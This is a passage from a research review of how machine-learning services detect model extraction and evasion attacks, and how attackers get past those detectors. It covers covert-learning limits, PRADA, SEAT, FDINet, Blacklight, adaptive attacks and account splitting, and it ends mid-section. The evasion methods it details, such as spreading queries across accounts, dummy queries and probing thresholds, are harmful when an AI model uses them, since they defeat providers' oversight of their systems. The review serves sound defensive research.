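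Canetti and Karchmer extend the method to decision trees of size up to a fixed power of n, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Here the learner can't decode individual answers, so it combines all of them to find parities of a few bits that agree with the function noticeably more or less often than chance. It then predicts the output by a weighted vote of those parities. Its predictions are nearly as accurate as those of the best such tree, even if the function isn't a tree. This needs a stronger, "subexponential" form of the assumption, under which the noisy problem stays unsolvable even for algorithms whose running time grows faster than any fixed power of n.

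### The limit on defences that only watch queries

Canetti and Karchmer pointed out that someone copying a commercial model is a learner of this kind, and that the provider's monitor is the observer. The attacker benefits because the monitor can't distinguish the masked queries from random ones. Hiding the model itself gains the attacker nothing, since the provider already has it.

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) proves an impossibility theorem about observational defences, which try to detect extraction by analysing queries. Such a defence is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches extractors before they copy the model. For models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute, no efficient observational defence that meets a basic form of completeness can be sound, unless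 the subexponential Learning Parity with Noise assumption is false.

The paper also shows that a model would be provably secure against extraction if it is hard to learn from random examples and its defence is both complete and sound. The impossibility theorem therefore rules out this way of securing decision trees, at least for defences that only analyse queries.

The theorem still holds when a defender compares queries across accounts, because the masked queries look random even to an observer who has all of them. The attack is also non-adaptive, so the attacker can write all the queries in advance and split them freely among accounts. Each masked query still counts towards an account's cap, so the attacker needs extra accounts as well as masks.

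Statistical and computational hiding fail in different circumstances. In Khilar's first proposition, the campaign and the lookalike have exactly the same distribution, so unlimited computing power would not help the provider. This hiding fails if no such lookalike exists, which the provider can check against its own traffic. With computational hiding, masked queries do differ from random ones, and an observer with unlimited time could find the difference by trying every possible mask. This hiding depends on an unproven assumption about noisy parities, which a better algorithm could overturn. Until then, watching for more weeks doesn't help the provider in practice.

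Anand, Caro and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Quantum Learning*, point out that covert learning as Canetti and Karchmer define it requires a hardness assumption and a limited observer. Their own versions avoid the assumption by giving the learner a second, private source of data about the unknown function, which someone copying a model through its API does not normally have. They also note that few new covert learning algorithms have appeared since 2021.

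### What this means for language models

None of these theorems covers a large language model. The decision-tree result concerns strings of bits and honest customers whose queries are uniformly random. Customers of a language model send sentences, and an account that sent random characters would be easy to spot and would get useless answers. The 2023 paper extends covert learning to inputs whose features are independent but not uniformly random, but only for functions that depend on very few features, and the words in a sentence are far from independent. The theorems also describe how the work grows with n, but don't give the number of queries for any real model.

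A distiller may not need cryptography to hide its queries. Anand and colleagues observe that if a function is easy to learn from random examples, the learner can ask for random examples and has nothing to hide. Similarly, an attacker distilling a language model might learn enough from the prompts that ordinary people send. Masking would matter only for skills that ordinary prompts rarely exercise, and nobody has shown how to mask queries in natural language. For those skills, the attacker must either accept Khilar's square-root limit or send unusual queries and risk detection.

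The theorems also apply only to providers that passively watch queries. Khilar suggests that a provider could slow down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and check whether their work moves to other accounts. Disguising the queries doesn't defeat this test, because the test depends on where the work goes, but an honest company with backup accounts would also shift its work.

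## Experiments on monitors that watch one account at a time

Between 2017 and 2023, several research teams built monitors to detect model extraction and tested them on simulated attackers. Most of these monitors analyze each account separately. An attacker with many accounts mainly cares how many queries a monitor needs to classify an account, since the attacker can keep every account below that number.

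### How much an account has learned

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor that estimates how well each user could already copy a decision tree. For each user, the monitor trains a separate tree on that user's queries and the answers, then compares it with the owner's tree on a validation set, a group of examples whose classes the owner knows.

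The comparison uses entropy, which measures how mixed the classes in a group are. If a share pᵢ of the group S belongs to class i, the entropy is

H(S) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

A good tree sends examples of different classes to different leaves, so the groups in its leaves are less mixed than S. The tree's information gain is H(S) minus the average entropy of its leaves, with each leaf weighted by its number of examples. The user's extraction status is the information gain of the user's tree as a percentage of that of the owner's tree.

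For example, suppose the validation set contains 50 approved and 50 refused loan applications, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The owner's tree separates them perfectly and gains 1 bit. If the user's tree has two leaves and sends one application in ten to the wrong leaf, each leaf has an entropy of 0.47 bits and the tree gains 0.53 bits. The extraction status is then 53%, although the copy is right 90% of the time. An owner who waits for a status of 90% would therefore act too late.

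Storing all queries and retraining a tree for every user takes a lot of storage and computation, so Kesarwani and colleagues also tried a measure that needs less. For each leaf of the owner's tree, the monitor records only the smallest and largest value of each feature among the user's queries that ended there. These values define a box, and the monitor adds up how much of each class's region the user's boxes cover. If a leaf covers ages 20 to 60 and incomes up to $100,000, and the user's queries there span ages 30 to 50 and incomes from $20,000 to $70,000, the box covers a quarter of the leaf.

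This measure also shows why it matters to look at users together. If two accounts each send one query to opposite corners of the same leaf, each account's box has zero size, so each appears to have learned nothing. If the monitor merges their records, the box covers the whole leaf.

Kesarwani and colleagues tested the monitor on four trees that Tramèr and colleagues had set up on BigML, including one that predicts a taxpayer's state and one that predicts how people like their steak. They simulated attackers who sent random queries and attackers who used Tramèr and colleagues' path-finding attack. In one experiment, ten users ran the path-finding attack at the same time. After 1,000 queries from each user, the extraction status was 28% for one user, 51% for three users combined and 69% for five. An owner who had asked for a warning at 50% would not have been warned about a user at 28%, even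 though three users together had passed the threshold.

However, each of the ten users ran the whole attack, which is probably why three of them together reached only 51%, far less than three times 28%. Attackers who gave each account a different part of the tree would waste fewer queries, so the experiment may understate what a real coalition could learn.

### Too many possible coalitions

A provider doesn't know which accounts to combine. With n users and coalitions of k, the number of groups to check is

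n! / (k! (n − k)!).

Ten users can form 252 different coalitions of five, 1,000 users about 8.25 trillion, and 100,000 users about 8 × 10²². The monitor would have to train a tree or merge records for each coalition, then repeat this for coalitions of six.

Kesarwani and colleagues therefore used a greedy search. The monitor picks the user who has learned the most, then adds whichever user increases the joint status the most, and repeats this until it has k users. Finding five among 1,000 users requires building 4,990 trees, which is feasible.

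The greedy search favours users who have each learned a lot, but a careful attacker's accounts have each learned little. On a busy service, the search would probably return five of the heaviest honest customers, who may well know most of the model between them. The joint status measures what a group could do by pooling its answers, not whether anyone is pooling them. The provider must also guess the group size k. If an attacker spreads 5,000 queries over 1,000 accounts, any five of them have made only 25 queries.

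### Distances between an account's queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) objected to the extraction status because an honest customer may also need to explore much of a model, and pointed out that nobody had measured its false alarms. The paper's monitor, also called PRADA, looks at how an account's queries relate to one another and ignores how much the account has learned.

The distances between random pairs of points in a bounded space, such as a cube, roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an honest customer's pictures to do the same. Many extraction attacks start from a few real pictures and generate the rest by moving every earlier picture a fixed step. This repeats the same few distances, which appear as spikes instead of a bell curve.

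PRADA applies this to each account as follows:

1. When a picture arrives, the monitor notes the label the model gives it and finds the closest earlier picture from the same account with the same label. It records the distance.
2. To save memory, it keeps a picture for later comparisons only if that distance is large enough. The cut-off is the average of the distances for the pictures already kept, minus one standard deviation.
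3. Once the account has more than 100 recorded distances, the monitor removes any that lie more than three standard deviations from the average.
4. It computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic W for the remaining distances and raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold δ.

For n distances with average x̄, the statistic is

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance and the aᵢ are constants that depend on what a sorted normal sample would look like. W lies between 0 and 1, and low values mean a poor fit to the bell curve.

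Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA against four attacks on two models, one that reads handwritten digits and one that recognizes German traffic signs. The line-search attack sends random pixels and then looks for points near the boundaries between classes. The fixed-step attack moves each picture away from its current label, and the random-target attack moves it towards a randomly chosen one. The colour attack changes brightness or colour at random. The table shows how many queries each attacker sent before PRADA raised an alarm.

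| Model and threshold δ | False alarms | Line search | Fixed step | Random target | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tried |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, without one type of customer | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

PRADA usually reacts soon after the attacker switches from real pictures to generated ones. In these tests, the switch came after 100 queries on the digit model and 430 on the sign model. A reaction at that point can already be late. With the best training method Juuti and colleagues tried, a copy of the digit model trained on only the 100 real pictures scored about 83% on agreement with the original, compared with about 98% after 102,400 queries. The sign model was harder to copy, with 32% agreement after the real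 pictures and at most 63% after 110,880 queries.

### What it costs to get past PRADA

A lone attacker can hide the spikes by adding dummy queries whose distances fill in the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes three to ten times as many extra queries as the attack itself. A fixed-step attack of 1,600 queries on the digit model needed 14,274 dummies. These numbers are lower bounds, because the team calculated which distances would be needed without producing the pictures. They tried four ways of producing them, such as adding noise to real pictures, and none worked.

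An attacker with several accounts can avoid sending dummy queries. PRADA only tests accounts with more than 100 recorded distances, so an attacker could send 100 queries from each of 16 accounts without triggering a test. At one cent per query, 14,274 dummy queries cost about $143, so 15 additional accounts are cheaper if each costs less than about $9.50. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with enough accounts can get past PRADA, but they did not test such an attack.

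Lowering the minimum of 100 would force the attacker to use more accounts, but it would also give the test less evidence. Juuti and colleagues set the minimum because W is not very informative when there are too few distances.

### Attackers who send ordinary pictures

PRADA detected every extraction attack its designers knew of, at least with a suitable threshold. But attackers do not have to generate pictures. In Knockoff Nets, an attack published in 2019, the attacker sends photographs from some other large collection and trains a copy on the model's answers. The distances among such photographs need not contain any spikes. Among other tests, *D-ADD* (2025) simulated this attack by sending pictures of clothing to a model trained on handwritten digits. It concludes that PRADA does not respond to Knockoff Nets or to two attacks in which a neural network generates the queries.

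SEAT, a detector that Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, also looks for similar queries, but it compares them with a similarity encoder rather than pixel by pixel. The encoder is a neural network that turns each picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. According to Zhao and colleagues, SEAT's designers trained the encoder on deliberately misleading examples and relied on the observation that extraction queries often have a different pattern of similarity from honest ones.

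In *FDINET*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) instead compared each query with the model's training pictures. For each class, their detector, FDINet, chooses anchors, which are training pictures that the model labels with high confidence. When a query arrives, the detector records the model's internal activity at five layers and measures how far it is from the activity for each anchor of the class the model assigned. These distances make up the feature distortion index. With 100 anchors per class, the index contains 500 numbers.

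A small neural network then classifies each query as harmless or suspicious from these numbers. Because one picture gives little evidence, FDINet raises an alarm only if the share of suspicious queries in a batch from the same account exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the average share for harmless batches plus three standard deviations.

Yao and colleagues ran all three detectors on six attacks. The table shows the share of attack batches that each detector flagged when the target model labelled small photographs of objects such as aeroplanes.

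| Detector | Queries per batch | Pictures altered step by step | Photographs from another collection | Pictures from a generator network | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PRADA | 500 | 100% | 28% | 30% | 36% |
| SEAT | 50 | 9% | 6% | 12% | up to 0.2% |
| SEAT | 500 | 91% | 55% | 75% | 0% |
| FDINet | 50 | 90% | 80% | 100% | 1.7% to 4.1% |
| FDINet | 500 | 91% | 90% | 100% | 0% |

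PRADA cannot flag batches of 50 queries because its test has not started by then. At 500 queries on one model, it flagged harmless batches more often than batches of photographs from another collection, so it did worse than chance at detecting that attack. On the other three models, its false-alarm rate was much lower, between 1% and 9%, but it still caught at most 28% of the photograph batches. These results come from a competing team that had to choose PRADA's settings itself.

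In SEAT's results, an account that sends 500 step-by-step pictures has a 91% chance of being flagged. If the attacker instead sends 50 from each of ten accounts, each account has about a 9% chance, so on average the provider catches about one account and misses the other 450 queries. FDINet avoids this weakness at 50 queries because it evaluates pictures individually and needs the batch only to reduce noise.

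But FDINet had an advantage in this comparison. Its classifier had to be trained on examples of suspicious pictures, and for three of the four models, its designers took these from the same public collections that the simulated attackers used for photographs from elsewhere, though never the same pictures. For the fourth model, which recognizes faces, the collections were different, and FDINet still flagged 84% of the Knockoff Nets batches at 50 queries. This suggests that it can generalize to some extent, at least from one collection of faces to another.

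FDINet also did worse against attackers who knew how it works. Yao and colleagues simulated attackers who changed each picture slightly so that the activity it produced inside the model resembled that of an anchor. On the object model, the detection rate for photographs from elsewhere fell from 80% to 32%. An attacker can also avoid detection by mixing in harmless pictures. Hiding 50,000 attack queries this way took between 75,025 and 240,634 additional pictures, depending on the attack and the model. Dilution is a general problem for detectors that score pictures. *SAME* (2023), which scores a picture partly by how well a neural network can reconstruct it, reports better detection as the share of attack queries rises from 1% to 90%.

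### Testing whether two accounts collude

Yao and colleagues noticed that queries from the same attack method have similar distortion scores, even when they come from different accounts. They used this to look for colluding accounts. For two accounts u and v, with nᵤ and nᵥ scores, they compute

t = (x̄ᵤ − x̄ᵥ) / (s · √(1/nᵤ + 1/nᵥ)),

where x̄ᵤ and x̄ᵥ are the average scores and s measures how much the scores vary. If t is so large that equal averages would produce it less than 5% of the time, which means above about 2 in either direction, the provider concludes that the accounts are unrelated. Otherwise it treats them as colluding.

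This is an unusual use of a t-test. The test can provide evidence that two averages differ, but a small t may only mean that there is too little data. Suppose two unrelated accounts have averages that differ by a tenth of s. With 50,000 scores each, t is about 16 and the provider correctly separates them. With 500 scores each, t is about 1.6, and with 50 it is 0.5, so in both cases the provider would wrongly accuse the accounts of colluding. Accounts that have sent fewer queries therefore seem to collude with more accounts.

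To avoid accusing honest customers, Yao and colleagues first apply FDINet's ordinary detector, then test only the flagged accounts for collusion by comparing them. This can help a provider work out which suspicious accounts belong together, but it cannot find a campaign whose accounts all pass the first check.

In their main experiment, Yao and colleagues simulated 100 clients that sent 50,000 queries each, 2 to 20 of which colluded. They report that the method classified over 91% of pairs correctly for every attack. Each colluding client sent as many queries as a lone attacker would, since a complete attack in their other experiments also took 50,000 queries. They did not test 20 accounts splitting one attack and sending 2,500 queries each.

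The 91% figure is also hard to interpret. If 20 of 100 clients collude, only 190 of the 4,950 possible pairs are colluding, so a method that never accused anyone would classify 96% of the pairs correctly. The paper's formula can also be read as counting only pairs within the colluding group, in which case 91% is a detection rate and the number of false accusations is unknown. Yao and colleagues do report one kind of mistake. Attackers who used Knockoff Nets looked much like attackers who used a different method with the same collection of photographs.

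There are far fewer pairs of accounts than possible coalitions, but the number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of accounts. A provider with 100,000 accounts has about 5 billion pairs. If the first check left 4,000 accounts, the provider would have about 8 million pairs to test, and if the test wrongly linked 1% of them, it would have 80,000 false links to investigate.

### Test sets in place of customers

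None of these monitors was tested on real customers. To measure PRADA's false alarms, Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 customers, each of whom sent 6,000 pictures drawn at random from one data set. Some sent digits or traffic signs from a different source than the model's training data, and some sent random pixels. The team divided each customer's queries into 120 groups of 50 and counted the groups that contained an alarm. The published false-alarm rate of 0.6% is therefore the share of groups that contained an alarm. If alarms were independent, about half of the customers would have at least one across their 120 groups. Alarms probably cluster in a few accounts, because PRADA keeps using the same record of distances, but readers cannot tell from the published rate how many customers would be affected.

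Real customers also don't pick pictures at random. Juuti and colleagues tested a more realistic case, a self-driving car that photographs each traffic sign 30 times as it approaches. Pictures of the same sign are very similar to each other and different from those of the next sign, so the distances between pictures do not fit the bell curve well. The threshold of 0.94, which PRADA needed to catch the random-target attack on the sign model, caused many false alarms for the car. The 0.1% in the table leaves out this type of customer. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA may not be reliable enough to use in every setting.

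The harmless queries in FDINet's experiments came from the same data sets as the models' training pictures. Juuti and colleagues had warned about assuming that harmless queries resemble the training data. If customers' photographs differ from the training pictures, for example because they use other cameras, a detector that measures distance from the training data may flag them along with attackers' queries.

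The samples were also small for a service with many customers. FDINet's 0% false-alarm rate for batches of 500 queries probably comes from about 100 harmless batches, since the published rates for that batch size are all whole percentages. No alarms in 100 batches is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If 100,000 customers each sent 500 queries, a 3% rate would produce about 3,000 false alarms.

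A provider must also store data for every account. PRADA needed between 1 and 30 megabytes for a customer who had sent 6,000 pictures, so 100,000 such customers could take up to 3 terabytes. The extraction monitor stores queries or summaries of them. Yao and colleagues note these storage requirements. They also mention a detector, proposed by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues in 2021, that uses how hard each sample is for the model and needs the training data. FDINet's ordinary detector does not store past queries, but its collusion test needs thousands of scores per account.

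All the models in these experiments classify small pictures or rows of a table. Yao and colleagues expected FDINet to work for language models too, but left testing this to later research. A customer who asks a language model for help with an essay may send twenty versions of the same paragraph, much as a car approaching a sign sends many similar pictures. Later studies, such as *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), examined language-model traffic.

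## Experiments on detectors that remember every user's queries

The queries in an evasion attack are nearly identical, so a provider can look for the repetition. Since 2019, researchers have built detectors that store past queries and search them for near-duplicates. Some keep a separate history for each account, while others compare each query with every user's past queries.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) lists the parts these detectors share. A feature extractor reduces each query to a short description, and a store holds the descriptions of earlier queries. If a new query's description is too similar to a stored one, the provider rejects the query or bans the account that sent it.

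### A separate history for each account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed what they believed was the first detector of this kind for evasion attacks. A similarity encoder, like SEAT's, turns each picture into 256 numbers, which the detector saves in the user's history. For each new picture, the detector finds the 50 most similar ones in that history and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the provider cancels the account.

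Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would raise an alarm, or about one in every 1,000 that a customer sends. They acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

They assumed that attackers can open any number of accounts but that each one takes some money or effort, such as linking a valid credit card or telephone number. They therefore measured how many accounts an attacker would lose before finding one misclassified picture. The target model sorted small photographs into ten classes and returned only a label. In all but the last row of the table, the attacker wanted a particular wrong label.

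| Simulated attack | Success rate | Average queries | Accounts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Following the boundary between two classes | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Gradient estimation, with the brightness of each picture changed at random | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| Gradient estimation, with a neural network altering each picture | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Building a rough local copy of the model, any wrong label | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

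In the first three rows, the attacker lost one account for about every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 earlier pictures for its average, so it caught these attacks almost as soon as it could, in effect capping each account at 50 similar queries. An attacker who stopped using each account after 50 queries would lose no accounts, and could use them again once the provider had deleted the old queries.

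The two attacks that altered the pictures are examples of what Chen and colleagues call query blinding. The attacker changes each picture so that it looks different to the detector, and hopes that the model's label stays the same. When the attacker used a neural network trained for this purpose, each account lasted about 138 queries. The same attack used up only 12 accounts against a simpler detector that measured distances pixel by pixel, so the original detector's encoder made a large difference.

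Chen and colleagues also calculated what an attacker with one account would pay to avoid detection. If the detector keeps a user's last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the suspicious ones by sending 10,000 unrelated pictures. At $1.50 per thousand queries, that costs $15 each time. Doing it 97 times costs about $1,500, compared with $20 for an attack on an undefended model. But an attacker who can get a new account for less than $15 would do that instead.

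Better attacks have since reduced the number of accounts needed. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues ran six attacks on the same detector, which needed between 2 and 21 accounts, including one for a preliminary test. Some of these attacks were easier because any wrong label counted as success or because the attacker could see the model's probabilities. Two of the six, like the attacks of Chen and colleagues, aimed for a particular label and used only the model's labels. These two needed 19 and 21 accounts, while Chen's needed at least 97, although the two teams measured the permitted change to the picture differently. At $10 per account, 21 accounts cost $210.

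### One history for everybody

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assumed that attackers control many accounts and network addresses. Their detector, also called Blacklight, therefore compares each query with the queries of all users. To make this fast, it stores a fingerprint of each picture:

1. It rounds every pixel value coarsely, in steps of 50, so that tiny changes usually disappear.
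2. It lays the values out in one long line and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, which give 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. It applies a one-way hash function to each run, together with a secret random value. The function turns the run into a number from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and even slightly different runs get unrelated numbers.
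4. It keeps the top 50 numbers as the fingerprint.
5. It flags the picture if its fingerprint shares more than 25 numbers with any stored fingerprint.

Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average it changes less than one of the 50 numbers in the fingerprint. An attacker cannot work out which changes would matter without knowing the secret value.

Li and colleagues derived an upper bound on the chance that two pictures match. If each picture has N hashes, D of which differ between the two, a fingerprint contains S of them and a match needs more than T in common, the chance is at most

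Σ C(N − D, k) · C(D, S − k) / C(N, S), summed over k from T + 1 to S,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the values above, two pictures that share half their hashes match at most about 44% of the time. If they share only a quarter, the chance is below one in 20,000.

When Blacklight flags a query, the provider refuses to answer it but leaves the account open. Li and colleagues preferred this to a ban because an honest customer then loses only one answer to a false alarm, and because an attacker would replace a banned account anyway.

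Blacklight was tested against five attacks on each of four image models. It detected every attack, usually within two to seven queries, though attacks that follow the boundary between classes took 19 to 48 queries to detect. No attacker who continued after the rejections succeeded within 100,000 queries. On the small photographs that Chen and colleagues had used, the per-account detector flagged less than 2% of each attack's queries, because it clears its history after every alarm and needs 50 more pictures before it can raise another. Attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded against it 78% to 100% of the time.

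Blacklight compares each query with all earlier queries from every account, so splitting an attack across accounts doesn't let more of its queries go unflagged. Extra accounts still help the attacker get around rate limits.

Rashid and Such's (2023) detector, *MalProtect*, pools all users' queries for the same reason. It protects models that recognize malware from a list of features a program has or lacks, such as the libraries it uses. An attacker adds features from harmless programs until the model accepts the malicious one. Rashid and Such found that detectors which look only for similar or unusual queries work much less well for malware than for images.

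MalProtect combines several signs of an attack, including the distances between queries, the features that recent queries share, and how well a neural network can reconstruct each query. Each sign gives a score between 0 and 1, and another model uses the scores to determine whether an attack is under way. Rashid and Such report that this cut the success rate of attacks by more than 80% for both Android and Windows programs. In their own tests, even an attacker who knew exactly how MalProtect works could not evade it to a significant extent.

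### What a shared history costs

Storage is the smallest burden. Li and colleagues estimate that fingerprints for a million queries take up 2 gigabytes, so a service with 10 million queries a day would need about 20 gigabytes for each day of queries it stores. Searching is also fast, because Blacklight looks up matching numbers in an index. Comparing one large picture directly with a million others took their server 23 minutes, while a fingerprint search through 100,000 stored queries takes a few milliseconds.

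No provider can keep every query forever, however, so an attacker can wait until the stored queries are deleted. Li and colleagues suggest clearing the store about once a day. They simulated an attacker who stops at each rejection and resumes after the next reset. The fastest of their five attacks then needed 1,092 resets on average, or about three years. Opening more accounts would not shorten this, but an attack that needs only 100 queries would take about 100 days at worst, and the attacker could work on many pictures at the same time.

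MalProtect drops the oldest query whenever a new one arrives, so there is no reset for an attacker to wait for. But when all customers share a history of fixed size, other customers' queries push out the attacker's. If the history holds a million queries and the service receives 10 million a day, each query stays for about 2.4 hours. The history has to grow with the number of customers to keep queries for the same length of time.

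These detectors can also raise false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that a series of stills from a security camera may look like an attack to detectors that rely on similarity. Pooling queries from all accounts makes this worse, because different people often send the same content. If a thousand users of a photo site upload the same popular picture on one day, Blacklight would answer the first and reject the other 999. Keeping a separate history for each account would mostly avoid this, because few people upload one picture fifty times.

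Published false-alarm rates probably understate this problem. Li and colleagues measured a rate that rounds to 0.0% on the small photographs, but their test set had only 10,000 pictures and few near-duplicates. Feng and colleagues ran about a million pictures from a related collection through Blacklight and measured 0.2%. Part of the difference may come from the larger store, which gives each new picture more chances to match. At 10 million queries a day, a 0.2% rate would mean 20,000 refused answers daily.

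A shared history can also reveal what other people have sent. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this on Blacklight's method in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. They sent it 1,000 pictures as ordinary users, then, as an attacker, sent those pictures again along with 1,000 new ones. The detector rejected every picture that a user had sent and none of the others, so the attacker could tell exactly which pictures had come from users.

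The attacker needs a copy of the picture, or something very close to it, so this method can confirm a suspicion but not reveal unknown pictures. That can still do harm, for example if an employer wants to know whether anyone has submitted a particular confidential document. The attacker gets only one try per picture before the next reset, because the test itself adds the picture to the store. Anyone could also submit a picture first so that the service refuses it when somebody else submits it.

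*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* concludes that a detector must pool users' histories to resist an attacker with many accounts, but that pooling them leaks information about users' queries. As a possible improvement, the paper suggests rejecting a query only after a randomly chosen number of similar ones, but it does not test this. It also notes that extraction monitors would have the same leak if they pooled queries across users.

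### Attackers who adapt

Li and colleagues tried to beat their own detector, Blacklight, by adding noise to the pictures, rotating them and making larger changes between queries. It still detected every attack that succeeded. It did less well when they let the attacker alter the picture more, detecting only 40% of two kinds of attack at four times the usual limit.

Feng and colleagues found a more effective approach, in which the attacker uses early rejections to estimate how similar two queries may be, then chooses queries just different enough to pass while still being useful. They adapted six existing attacks this way and tested them against three detectors that reject queries. Two of these were PIHA, a pooled detector that, like Blacklight, compares image fingerprints, and IIoT-SDA, which looks for malicious software in industrial equipment and keeps a history for each account.

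| Detector | History | Task | Success of original attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | All users | Small photographs | 0% | 81–99% |
| Blacklight | All users | Large photographs | 0% | 38–100% |
| Blacklight | All users | Faces | 0% | 73–100% |
| PIHA | All users | Small photographs | 0–29% | 67–99% |
| PIHA | All users | Large photographs | 0–28% | 46–100% |
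| PIHA | All users | Faces | 0–39% | 70–100% |
| IIoT-SDA | Each account | Malicious software | 0–91% | 30–100% |

The ranges cover the six attacks. The original attacks stopped at the first rejection, which makes the "before" figures somewhat too favorable to the detectors. This probably matters little for Blacklight, since Li and colleagues also found no successes when attackers continued after a rejection.

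Most of the adapted attacks took fewer than 10,000 queries, and Feng and colleagues estimated that the additional queries cost $1 to $18 per picture at commercial prices. A stricter threshold raised Blacklight's false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The attacks succeeded 63% to 95% of the time against Blacklight and PIHA running together.

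Pooling every user's queries had removed the advantage of splitting an attack across accounts, but these attackers needed only one account to learn what the detector would accept. A provider could make this harder by banning the account after each rejection. If the detector rejected a tenth of the queries in an attack of 1,540, the attacker would lose 154 accounts. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, honest customers would also lose an account for every 500 queries they sent, on average.

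*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* proposes a newer detector, which uses the probabilities the model returns over time as well as the similarity of the queries. It also discusses an earlier method that flags accounts with many queries for which the model's two most likely labels are almost tied. Such queries suggest that someone is searching along the boundary between two classes. However, an attacker can spread them across several accounts, and one who has reached the boundary may already be close to success. Blacklight's record suggests that any new detector needs to be tested, preferably by people other than its designers, against attacks designed to defeat it.

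### When only some queries are expensive

Many services have a simpler defence than a history of similar queries. A social network that filters out forbidden pictures can count how many times the filter has caught each user, and suspend those who reach a limit. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that attackers should then care less about the total number of queries than about the number that the filter flags. They write the attacker's cost as

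Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where c₀ is the ordinary cost of a query and c_flagged the additional cost of a flagged one. If an account survives f flagged queries and a new one costs c, then c_flagged is about c/f.

"Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs" reports that flagged queries made up half or more of the total in existing attacks. Many of them came from searching for the point between a forbidden picture and a harmless one at which the filter changes its answer. The usual method tests the midpoint, then the midpoint of the remaining half, and so on. With 10,000 possible positions, this takes about 14 queries, roughly seven of them flagged. Starting from the harmless end and moving in small steps takes up to 10,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. The title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can be dropped without breaking,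 using few eggs.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested both attacks on a commercial filter for sexual images. The original attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and the modified attack needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. The filter did not penalize users for flagged queries, so the researchers calculated how many accounts the attacks would need under rules like those of Meta, which restricted an account for a day after seven violations. At seven flagged queries per account, the original attack needs 25 accounts and the modified one needs 12. The modified attack uses 86 more queries but 13 fewer accounts, so at one cent per query it is cheaper whenever an account costs more than about seven cents.

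Other attacks gained much less. For one type, the modified version reduced flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 but sent 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. This helps the attacker only if avoiding one flagged query is worth sending about a thousand more ordinary ones. Debenedetti and colleagues think this is possible because they estimate, from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, that one account can send 1,000 to 10,000 times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones.

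*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticizes the earlier work for ignoring the cost of unflagged queries, since some of these attacks send millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. It develops attacks that account for the cost of both kinds. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects from the defender's side that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to make a provider suspicious. This objection is stronger if the provider can see that the queries belong together. If an attacker spreads 79 flagged pictures over 12 accounts, each account has six or seven, which may look like ordinary misbehaviour.

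A provider could also combine a limit on flagged queries with a pooled history of queries from all accounts. An attacker who moves in small steps to avoid the filter sends many more pictures that are nearly identical, which Blacklight is designed to detect. Debenedetti and colleagues did not test their attacks against such detectors.

All of these methods rely on repetition, but a harmful task divided among several accounts may not involve any. For example, a fraudster might ask for a polite letter from a bank through one account, a payment page through another and a list of common customer questions through a third. These requests don't resemble each other, and each is harmless on its own. To catch the fraud, a detector with memory would have to recognize that the answers fit together, without also flagging the many honest businesses that ask for the same things.

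## Experiments on linking accounts that work together

To detect a task split across several accounts, a provider first has to identify which accounts belong together. Records other than the queries themselves often help. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign that the company traced to a competitor through request metadata and infrastructure indicators. If an attacker leaves no such links, the provider can use only the content and timing of the queries.

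Khilar tested the first kind of evidence, the content of queries, in the preprint that contains the propositions on the limits of monitoring. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), a later preprint, tests the timing of queries. Khilar is an independent researcher working alone, and no other team appears to have replicated or answered either preprint, so the numbers are provisional. However, Khilar wrote down predictions before each experiment and published the ones that failed, 74 of 184 in the content study and 16 of 68 in the timing study.

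### Testing a whole window of traffic

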